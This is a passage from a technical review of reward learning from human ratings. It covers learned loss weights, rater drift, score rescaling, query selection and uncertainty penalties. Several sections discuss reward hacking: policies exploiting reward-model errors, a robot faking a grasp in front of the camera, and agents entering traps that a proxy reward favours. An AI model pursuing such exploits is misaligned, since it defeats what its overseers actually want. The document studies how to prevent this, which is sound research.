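The optimiser can matter as much as the weighting. Elich and colleagues trained the same networks with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. On Cityscapes with SegNet, uncertainty weighting performed best with Adam, but a different method performed best with SGD. In all four combinations of dataset and network, no specialised method with SGD beat equal weights with Adam on every measure.

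These studies mostly concern images and text, and Xin and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their findings hold in reinforcement learning. But fitting a reward model to ratings is supervised learning, so the warnings about fixed weights apply to that step. Later policy training could enlarge or hide small differences between reward models.

The usual argument for learned weights is that tuning takes too many trials. With three tasks and steps of 0.1, Kirchdorfer and colleagues had to try 36 combinations, and with 40 tasks a search was infeasible. Wu and colleagues have only two objectives, so there is one ratio to tune. A grid in steps of 0.1 needs nine values, but it can miss the best ratio if the losses differ greatly in size. On Cityscapes, for instance, the best weights were 0.02 for object classes and 0.98 for depth. Nine ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, each about three times the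 one before, would cover a wider range.

None of these trials requires training an agent for 4 million steps. The experimenter can fit a reward model with each ratio and test it on held-out ratings, for example by counting how often the model predicts a higher return for the segment with the higher rating. That score does not depend on the units of either loss or on the assumed spacing of the classes. Only the best fixed ratio and the learned weights would then need full training runs.

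## Testing whether the learned weights follow human variability

Wu and colleagues argue that learned weights let the reward model rely on whichever objective better captures human feedback "at a given stage of learning", and compare this to the way people "shift focus between discrete categories and continuous scales". Both statements suggest that the weights respond to something in the rater, but "stage of learning" can mean three different things.

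- The rater's stage: people get practice, grow tired, or adopt a new standard after seeing the first fluent run.
- The agent's stage: as the policy improves, the clips show better behaviour, which may be easier or harder to judge.
- The reward model's stage: each training step brings the predictions closer to the ratings, even if nobody supplies a new rating.

By the second hour of a live session, the rater is more tired, the robot walks better and the reward model fits better, so a change in the weights could come from any of these.

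In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, only the reward model's stage of training could have had much effect on the learned weights. The synthetic ratings followed fixed boundaries and came from early in training, so they did not include a changing rater or much of the agent's later progress. The experiments can show that the combined loss learns useful rewards from perfectly consistent ratings, but not whether λ responds to a changing rater. Without a record of λ over training, they also cannot show how far the weights moved.

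### Rating noise plus misfit

At its best value, λ² equals the current loss. For the regression objective, that loss is the average squared gap between the target return y, which comes from the rating, and the prediction f. If μ is the average target that a segment would get over many repeated ratings, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}^2=\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[(y-\mu)^2\big]}_{\text{rating noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[(\mu-f)^2\big]}_{\text{misfit}} .$$

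Kharyal and colleagues use the same split between misfit and noise to analyse their ranking loss. Training can remove only the misfit. With several unidentified raters, the noise term also includes the differences between them.

Two hypothetical raters illustrate why λ² is hard to interpret. As the reward model improves, one rater's noise stays the same, while the other rater tires and their noise doubles.

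| | Rating noise | Misfit | λ² | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rater, early | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Steady rater, late | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Tiring rater, early | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Tiring rater, late | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

For the steady rater, λ² falls by three quarters and the weight quadruples, as if the ratings had become more reliable. λ² stays the same for the tiring rater because the better fit exactly offsets the extra noise.

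The split holds for ratings the reward model has not trained on. On its training data, a flexible model also fits some of the noise. In ordinary linear regression with 500 parameters and 2,000 ratings, a noise variance of 0.20 leaves an average training loss of 0.15, even if the model has exactly the right form. A network that memorised its ratings would bring λ² close to zero.

The agent's stage can also affect λ² through the spacing of the targets. Suppose a rater always wavers evenly between two neighbouring classes. With the 50-step targets, the noise variance is 2.66 if those classes are 0 and 1, but 0.02 if they are 3 and 4. If the clips improve from the bottom of the scale to the top, the noise term falls by a factor of about 130, even though the rater is just as indecisive.

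Expected cross-entropy splits similarly, into the entropy of the rater's answers and a penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. With five equal classes and k = 30, RbRL never gives "ok" a probability above 0.62, so the loss on a clip rated "ok" is at least 0.48. For such clips, λ_cls² would stay at 0.48 or more even if the rater called them "ok" every time.

A shift in weight from one objective to the other also does not mean that the rater has changed how they judge. Suppose the targets are one unit apart and the reward model has no misfit. A rater first calls a clip "good" 90% of the time and "neutral" 10% of the time, but later the split is 70% and 30%. The regression loss rises from 0.09 to 0.21 and the cross-entropy from 0.33 to 0.61, so regression's weight falls from 3.6 to 2.9 times that of classification. The rater has only become less consistent, but the change in weights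 could be mistaken for a move from judging distances to picking categories.

### One number for every rating

Even if λ² included no misfit, it would still be an average of the noise variance over all the ratings. If one person's noise variance is 0.1 and another's is 0.7, and each gives half the ratings, the average is 0.4. Two people with a variance of 0.4 each would produce the same λ². If the less consistent person instead gave 80% of the ratings, λ² would rise to 0.58, even though neither person's variance had changed.

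The average also discards information that could improve the reward model. If each of the two people rates a clip once and neither is biased, a plain average of their ratings has a variance of 0.20. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its noise variance would reduce this to 0.09. Wu and colleagues' method cannot achieve this reduction because it gives every rating within an objective the same weight.

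### What the weights may still be good for

Even if the learned weights, λ, don't follow the rater's variability, the method is worth using if they help train a better reward model or save the experimenter from tuning a ratio. Wu and colleagues also describe the λs as the model's confidence in each objective, which is easier to defend than their claim about human decision-making.

λ² may also approximate the average noise late in training. If the noise is 0.20 and the misfit has fallen to 0.02, λ² is 0.22, only 10% too high. However, an experimenter who sees 0.22 cannot tell whether it consists of 0.20 noise and 0.02 misfit or of 0.05 noise and 0.17 misfit. Hidden repeats can settle this. Once the two figures agree, the experimenter could use λ² to monitor the noise between rounds of repeats. A later rise would be a reason to collect more, since unfamiliar behaviour can also raise λ² by increasing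 the misfit.

### A proposed test

The test proposed below could show whether λ responds to a rater, to training, or to both. Its numbers are predictions.

1. Program four simulated raters for a task with a built-in reward. One makes no errors. The other three make random errors whose size stays constant, rises or falls over the session.
2. Draw the clips in random order from a fixed collection that covers the agent's whole training. The quality of the clips then stays the same on average, so a change in the ratings cannot come from the agent.
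3. Divide the session into blocks, and hide 100 repeated clips in each.
4. Train the reward model on one block at a time. If it trains on all the ratings so far, λ² averages old noise with new. With noise rising steadily from 0.1 to 0.4, the average at the end would be 0.25.
5. Log both λs throughout, along with both losses on held-out ratings.
6. Repeat the training with all targets multiplied by 10, and again with evenly spaced targets.
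7. Compare the learned weights with the best fixed ratio, chosen on separate validation ratings. Judge both by how well they predict held-out ratings.

If the misfit falls from 0.80 to 0.05 for every rater, the regression objective should behave as follows.

| Simulated rater | Noise, start to end | λ², start to end | λ² minus the error-free rater's λ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 to 0 | 0.80 to 0.05 | |
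| Constant | 0.20 to 0.20 | 1.00 to 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.20 |
| Rising | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.90 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Falling | 0.40 to 0.10 | 1.20 to 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.10 |

λ² falls for all four raters, including the one whose noise quadruples. A downward curve is therefore no evidence that λ follows the rater. Subtracting the error-free rater's λ² recovers the noise in this example, but real runs will be less tidy, because noisy ratings usually leave the model with more misfit. The hidden repeats provide a separate check. With 100 pairs per block and normal errors, an estimated noise variance has a standard error of about 14%, which is precise enough to detect a doubling.

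Multiplying the targets by 10 should not affect the relative changes in λ_reg², so changing the targets' spacing is a more informative test. If λ_reg² rises over the session with evenly spaced targets but falls with logarithmically spaced ones, the direction of change depends on the target formula, and λ_reg² cannot be used to measure the rater's consistency.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
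| After the subtraction, λ² rises and falls with the noise in the repeats | λ responds to rating noise as well as to training |
| λ² follows the same path for all four raters | λ reflects only the reward model's training |
| Learned weights beat tuned fixed weights only when the noise changes | Adapting to the rater improves the reward model |
| Learned weights win by as much with error-free ratings | The weights help as an optimisation device |
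| Tuned fixed weights do equally well throughout | Learned weights save tuning time |

A shorter version of the test is to train the reward model until its held-out loss stops improving, then double the rater's noise from 0.20 to 0.40. If the misfit stays at 0.05, λ² should rise from 0.25 to 0.45. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.00005 for λ, this change would take about 3,400 updates, so the experimenter has to allow time for it. Logging the loss itself avoids the delay.

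The test should start with the simulated raters because their noise is known. Researchers could then run the same procedure with people, repeating some clips without telling them to measure how the noise in their ratings changes. Some blocks could use very short clips to try to make the ratings noisier.

### How much people change in one session

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, had 90 online workers rate 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then rate the same clips again in the same order without being told that they repeated. Half the workers labelled each clip "good" or "bad", and half scored it from 0 to 10. Since the clips were identical, any change in ratings between the two passes came from the workers.

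The workers who chose between two labels repeated their answer for 76.3% of the clips. Those who gave scores repeated them exactly for 25.2% of the clips, came within one point for 58.2%, and came within two for 77.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as labels if small mismatches are allowed. But the comparison depends on how large a mismatch is allowed, since random scores would fall within two points of each other 40% of the time, while random labels would match 50% of the time.

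Many people also changed their overall standard. The average score moved by more than half a point for 41 of the 45 scorers, and the share of "good" labels moved by more than five percentage points for 33 of the 45 labellers. Noise explains some of these shifts. Labellers changed 23.7% of their answers, and random changes at that rate would move about 30% of labellers past the five-point threshold. For scorers, the agreement figures suggest that noise would typically move the average by only about 0.2 points, so most of their shifts were probably real. About two thirds of the shifts were upwards.

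A stricter statistical test still found changes in 27 scorers and 15 labellers. It compared each person's whole set of answers in the two passes rather than their answers to each clip, so it detects a rater who became more generous or harsher but can miss one who gave the same mix of scores to different clips. Because the clips were repeated only once, it is also unclear how the changes developed over time. A person could have drifted steadily or settled into a new standard after a few minutes.

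### Rater parameters that change over time

Researchers in educational testing model such changes directly. The many-facet Rasch model, which they use to adjust exam marks for strict and lenient examiners, gives each rater a severity. With time-varying parameters, it can take the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{class }c)}{P(\text{class }c-1)}=\phi_t\,(\theta-\delta_c-\beta_t),$$

where θ is the quality of the clip, δ is the boundary between the two classes, β is the rater's severity at time t and φ is their discrimination. A rise in β makes the rater stricter. A rise in φ makes them less noisy, because their labels depend more sharply on quality. RbRL's formula has the same shape, with k and the class widths setting the slope, but k stays the same for every rater and every moment.

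*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) links each period's severity to the one before. Earlier models estimated every period separately, which wastes information if raters change gradually. Suppose that a rater's severity was 0.2 last period, with a standard error of 0.2, and that severity usually changes by about 0.2 per period. The new ratings alone give an estimate of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.4. Combining them with last period's estimate gives 0.33, with a standard error of 0.23. However, the linked model responds more slowly to sudden changes, such as when a rater rereads the instructions and immediately becomes stricter.

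Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let discrimination change over the session and let each rater's severity depend on the previous item. They applied the model to data from 100 people who each rated ten odours on four qualities, including pleasantness and warmth. Average discrimination rose from about 0.86 for the first odour to 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. For an odour one unit above the boundary between two classes, this rise would increase the odds of the higher class over the lower one from 2.4 to 3.0. The study rotated the order of the odours, so the rise probably reflects practice more than easier items late in the sequence.

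The changes over time were small compared with other differences. Adding them improved the WAIC, a measure of expected predictive accuracy on new data, by only 13.8 points, whereas allowing for how particular raters and scales responded to particular odours had already improved it by about 1,500. The previous odour's estimated effect was large for some people but too uncertain to rule out zero, which is unsurprising with ten odours per person. The model also uses one discrimination curve for everyone, so it cannot show whether one person tires while another improves.

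An experimenter using RbRL could apply a simple form of this idea by setting a separate k for each block of ratings. For example, if hidden repeats showed that the noise variance in the middle of a five-class scale had risen from 0.41 to 1.48, the experimenter could lower k from 30 to 5. Each later rating would then have less influence on the reward model through the loss.

### A changed rater or a changed agent

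Average ratings can change during training because the agent has changed or because the raters are stricter or more lenient than before. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) had to separate these causes for an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches over about five months. One reviewer worked on every batch. Another joined in May, scored about half of each later batch and was 0.79 standard deviations stricter on the same batches. That alone would lower a batch's average by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the raw scores levelled off. After adjusting for the reviewers, they found that the agent had improved by 0.53.

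The adjustment works because the reviewers overlapped. Both rated the same agent within each batch, so the gap between their average scores measures the difference in their severity, provided neither got the harder recordings. But the adjustment also assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If both had become more lenient by 0.3, the adjusted scores would have risen by 0.3 even if the agent hadn't improved. Support tickets about the interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This independent evidence suggests at least some of the improvement was real, but not how much.

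A more direct check is to have raters score old recorded clips again, mixed in with new ones. Suppose the average rating of new clips rises from 2.0 to 2.9, while the average for the old clips rises from 2.0 to 2.4. If the raters' standard moved equally for all clips, the change in standard accounts for 0.4 of the increase and the agent's improvement for the other 0.5. A wider range of behaviour can shift the middle of the scale more than the ends, so the old clips should cover the whole range of quality.

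An interface can also be designed to prevent drift. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored a robot's behaviour while looking at four examples they had already scored, two with similar predicted returns and two with similar movements. They could revise the old scores to apply a new standard to past behaviour. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for pressing a button, but at most four people took part, and the test did not measure whether the examples made them more consistent. If people copy the score of a similar example, they will also copy its error, and hidden repeats will then understate the noise.

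### Rescaling scores from a changing rater

Yu and colleagues developed a method called STEADY that adjusts each person's scores as they arrive. It keeps two groups of scores, one for behaviour the person likes and one for behaviour they dislike. It sorts the first 20 scores by whether they are above that person's average. It then adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores in one group would have to move to match the other.

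Suppose the low pile contains 2, 3 and 4 and the high pile contains 7, 8 and 9. Adding a new score of 6 to the high pile leaves the piles' averages 4.5 apart, while adding it to the low pile leaves them 4.25 apart, so STEADY treats the score as positive. For a generous rater with 6, 7 and 8 in the low pile and 9, 9 and 10 in the high pile, even a new 8 goes into the low pile. STEADY then weights each score by its position within its pile and relative to the other pile. If a score fits both piles, STEADY also swaps extreme scores between them to reduce the overlap.

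To test the method, Yu and colleagues trained a separate button-pressing policy on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. With STEADY, the average return was 4.22 higher than with good-or-bad labels and 5.12 higher than with raw scores minus 5. It was also 4.99 higher than when they counted scores above 5 as good and the rest as bad.

These gains may come mainly from learning each person's usual scale. STEADY keeps old scores in its piles, so if a person's standard changes after a hundred ratings, the piles shift slowly. A comparison method that judged each score against only the 20 most recent ones could adapt much faster, yet it did worst, 6.07 below STEADY. When the robot behaves well for a while, recent scores rise, and this method counts some good clips as bad because it treats the robot's change as a change in the person's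 standard. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their short experiment did not address long-term changes.

### Merging and adding rating classes

R4, the ranking method of Kharyal and colleagues, can merge and add classes during training because its loss uses only their order. In their experiments with a learning agent, R4 merged classes after the first 40 ratings. For the walking task, this reduced the total from 16 classes to 10, and the number covering returns from 0 to 100 fell from eight to three.

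Merging classes can remove some of the contradictions that drift creates. Suppose a rater puts immediate falls in class 0 and brief standing in class 1, then grows stricter and puts brief standing in class 0 as well. Once the two classes are merged, the old and new ratings agree. The reward model can no longer distinguish falls from brief standing, but that matters less when the agent can already walk. If the stricter rater also moves a competent walk from class 8 to class 7, and those classes stay separate, that contradiction remains.

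With simulated ratings on six tasks, R4 learned faster than all four rival methods on three and reached a higher final return on four. These results do not show that changing the classes helped, because R4 also used a different loss, collected more ratings early in training and chose clips differently. Kharyal and colleagues tested versions without the last two features, but none that kept the same classes throughout. For the humanoid standing task, they list only one set of class boundaries for the whole of training, so R4's advantage there (a return of 537, against 5 for RbRL) must have come from something else.

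The classes also changed on a preset schedule, and the simulated rater always sorted returns correctly into the current classes. The study with people did not test changing classes during training either, because each method trained on a finished set of ratings. A test of whether flexible classes cope with a shifting standard would need raters whose standards shift, and would compare R4 trained on fixed classes with R4 trained on changing ones.

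## Using the uncertainty to choose queries and train the policy

People can rate only a small share of what an agent does, so researchers have to choose which clips to show them and how much to rely on the reward model's predictions for the rest when training the policy. An estimate of uncertainty can help with both decisions, but only if it separates uncertainty from a lack of data from uncertainty caused by inconsistent ratings.

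### Which clip to rate next

To find gaps in what a reward model has learned, a program can train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same ratings but start from different random weights. The models' scores tend to be similar for behaviour that people have rated often and to differ for behaviour that nobody has rated. In their synthetic experiments, White and colleagues had every model in an ensemble score each candidate segment, then requested a rating for the segment whose scores had the largest standard deviation.

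Choosing the segment with the noisiest ratings would work much worse. The table compares two invented clips. All figures are standard deviations in rating classes.

| | Hop on one leg | Walk with a stumble |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the clip's average rating | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rating noise | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Total spread expected in the next rating | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Uncertainty about the average after one more rating | 0.36 | 0.20 |

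One rating of the hop more than halves the uncertainty about its average, while one rating of the stumble barely reduces the uncertainty about its own. Even ten more ratings of the stumble would lower that uncertainty only to 0.17. Yet a program that selects for the noisiest ratings or the largest total spread will choose the stumble, and it will keep choosing stumbles because more ratings don't remove the noise.

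The size of the noise determines how many ratings a clip needs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of four independent ratings has a typical error of 0.6/√4 = 0.3. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share.

Errors can also be partly shared. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this case for AI judges, but the formula applies equally to people. If n errors have a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

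$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right).$$

With σ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, four ratings leave a typical error of 0.47 instead of 0.3, and no number of ratings can bring it below 0.42.

Shared errors limit ensembles too. Suppose five reward models each have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their scores will typically fall only about 0.28 from their average, but that average will typically be off by about 0.96. If all five learned from a rater who mistook speed for quality, they will all score a lurching run highly. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error cannot be detected from the scores alone, so the experimenter needs some outside evidence of quality.

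### Selected and random queries

Selecting clips by disagreement has often failed to beat choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods on 12 simulated control tasks. With error-free synthetic comparisons, its own selection method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks, but performed so poorly on two that its average looked worse than random selection's. With comparisons from crowd workers, no method did better with selected queries than with random ones. The paper's method assumes a single rater, so differences between the workers may be part of the reason.

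The evidence from language models is similar. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which ensemble selection did no better than random sampling. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, which would explain the result. Another possible reason, raised in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), is that a strong language model may already produce replies so varied and relevant that a random sample leaves little to improve on.

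A selection rule can also use predicted quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds an ensemble of small networks to a fixed language model and computes upper and lower bounds for each reply's reward by adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. If the multiple is 1, a gait with a predicted return of 1.0 ± 0.8 has an upper bound of 1.8, and one with 3.0 ± 0.6 has an upper bound of 3.6. The second gait is less uncertain but probably more important to rate, because the policy is more likely to adopt it.

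Given these results, an experimenter should test whether choosing clips by disagreement helps before relying on it. They could choose half of the first few hundred clips this way and half at random, train a reward model on each half, and compare the two models on other randomly chosen clips.

### Lowering an uncertain reward

To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, experimenters often subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

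$$\tilde r=\mu-c\,U,$$

where μ is the ensemble's average prediction, U is its uncertainty and c is a constant. Several papers write c as λ, but it has nothing to do with the λs that Wu and colleagues learn. In the example below, U is the variance of five predictions and c is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Five predicted returns | Mean | Variance | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.004 | 3.00 |
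| Headlong dive | 5, 5, 4, 4, 1 | 3.8 | 2.16 | 2.72 |

Without the penalty, the policy would learn to dive. With any c above about 0.37, it learns to walk.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this penalty on language models. They used a large reward model instead of people to label preferences, and in some experiments they made 25% of the labels wrong. They trained an ensemble of five smaller reward models on these labels, had a language model write up to 12,500 replies to each prompt, and kept the reply that the ensemble scored highest.

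The ensembles improved the quality of the chosen replies over a single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of this gain came simply from combining five models, since a plain average also helped. But with noisy labels, choosing by the plain average eventually led to worse replies as the number of candidates grew, while choosing by the penalised score or the lowest of the five scores did not.

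The penalty was less effective when Coste and colleagues trained the language model with PPO. It reduced the exploitation of errors, but stopped it only when they added a small second penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model. Without an ensemble, the second penalty needed a weight of 0.2 and noticeably reduced performance.

Afrin and Shihab found less benefit in a smaller test. Five AI judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing by the penalised score gave a correct answer to 13 problems, and choosing by the plain average gave one to 12. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this test could hardly have detected a modest advantage.

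### How large a penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive a value for c. They imagine an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays a cost for departing from it. If β sets the size of that cost, the policy should maximise

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathrm{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For a normal distribution, this equals μ − σ²/(2β), so c = 1/(2β). A very large β gives the plain average, and a β near zero gives the lowest prediction in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, though they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes.

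The simple formula can penalise too heavily when β is small. With β = 0.25, c is 2 and the dive's penalised return is −0.52, although none of the five models predicted less than 1. The full expression gives 1.40. The variance is also uncertain, since an estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues add that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty, which Gleave and Irving's result puts in doubt.

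### Reward-robust training

In 2024 Yan and colleagues combined an ordinary reward with a worst-case one. Their reward model has five outputs, or heads, which share most of a network, and each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the ordinary reward, and the lowest score from any head supplies the worst case. They train the policy on a weighted average of the two. If the ordinary reward is 5 and the worst-case reward is 1, a weight of 0.4 on the ordinary reward gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6.

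After 800 training steps, this raised average accuracy on a set of benchmarks over ordinary training by 2.42% with a weight of 0.4 and by 2.03% with a weight of 0.6. Training on the lowest score alone beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Yan and colleagues suggest that missing one good answer harms a language model less than pursuing a wrong one, because a prompt usually has several good answers.

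Another of their experiments suggests that part of the gain may come from a weaker training signal rather than from detecting errors. They replaced every head's score with a random number, so the scores carried no information. Training on the lowest of the five random numbers still did less harm than training on a single one, and a constant reward did the least harm. The lowest of five standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single number, so it changes the policy less.

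Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources such caution requires or apply it elsewhere. Earlier in 2024, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposed an uncertainty estimate that works with an existing reward model and needs less memory and computation than an ensemble. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst case over an ensemble in a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses no penalty and sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model, whose verdicts are used directly in policy training. For robot clips, a person could judge the uncertain cases instead.

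### Discounting for human disagreement

All these methods measure uncertainty in the reward model. In April 2026 *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* added disagreement among annotators. With the paper's settings, the score of an action is

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h},$$

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's long-run value, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of three annotators' rewards. An action worth 4 with σ_m = 0.2 and σ_h = 0.8 scores 2.0, so it loses to an action worth 2.5 with both figures at 0.1, which scores 2.08. The formula works as intended only for positive values. If an action is worth −4, the same uncertainty raises its score to −2.

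The main tests use a grid in which the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and 4 for entering a trap, although the hidden true objective penalises entering traps. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, an agent using a standard algorithm visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes. With the new method, the agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer.

However, another table in the paper reports only 10 visits for the new method on the same grid over the same number of episodes. The returns for a smaller grid are also puzzling. The agent's observed return of 9.1 fits a direct walk to the goal, but its true return of −4.0 matches wandering until time ran out. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but they differ by 13.1.

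A program, not people, generated the three annotators' rewards by adding random noise to the true reward. For the third annotator, the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the experimenter had in effect marked the traps with disagreement. If "true reward" means the hidden objective, averaging the annotations would also have exposed the traps.

Even with this help, discounting by model uncertainty reduced trap visits more than discounting by annotator disagreement. On the small grid, the ordinary agent visited traps 16.2 times. Discounting by disagreement alone reduced this to 9, discounting by model uncertainty alone reduced it to 4, and using both reduced it to about 0. The paper acknowledges that real feedback also reflects biases, fatigue and changing preferences, and that the method still needs to be tested with people.

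### Ignorance and disagreement

Penalising uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge guards against exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty is temporary, because a good hop will regain its reward once people have rated a few hops. But a cautious policy may never hop, which would leave people with no clips of hopping to rate. An experimenter can avoid this by deliberately collecting some behaviour that the reward model is uncertain about for people to rate, while still penalising uncertainty when training the policy.

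Disagreement between people may never go away. The April 2026 paper presents this as an advantage, because σ_h stays high at the traps even after the models agree, so the penalty on it keeps the agent from returning to them. But the same penalty would permanently discourage any behaviour on which people's tastes differ.

Suppose 60% of people rate a lively gait 4 and 40% rate it 1, while everyone rates a plodding gait 2. The lively gait has the higher average, 2.8, but its variance is 2.16. Subtracting c = 0.5 times the variance lowers its score to 1.72, so the robot chooses the plodding gait. With more ratings, we could estimate the variance more precisely, but we would not reduce it.

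Penalising variance is a poor way to protect the 40% who dislike the lively gait, because it also penalises behaviour that some people like unusually well. If everyone rates the plod 1, while 90% rate another gait 1 and 10% rate it 4, nobody prefers the plod. Yet the other gait has a mean of 1.3 and a variance of 0.81, so its penalised score is 0.90, below the plod's 1. A minimum acceptable rating would protect the people who object without rejecting this gait in favour of the plod.

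A penalty is easier to justify when people disagree about facts. If two raters think a robot has grasped a cup and a third notices that the robot is only holding its hand in front of the camera, the disagreement is a useful warning. Even then, showing everyone a second camera angle would be better than a permanent penalty. When people have seen the same facts and still want different things, the experimenter has to decide whose preferences count, and calling the disagreement uncertainty hides that decision.

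This also applies to reward models that estimate a variance for each item from people's disagreement, as Fang and colleagues do. An experimenter could use this variance to find replies that people disagree about, but subtracting it from the reward would favour replies that people rate alike. Random noise in one person's ratings is even less reason for a penalty. If many ratings have established that a stumbling walk averages 2.5, the policy can be trained on that average, however much the individual ratings vary.

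The uncertainty parameters of Wu and colleagues cannot help choose queries or train the policy, because each λ is the same for every segment. It cannot be used to rank the segments a person might rate next, and subtracting a multiple of it from every segment's return would leave their order unchanged. An experimenter who wants to keep the combined loss could train several reward models with it and use their disagreement, which varies by segment.
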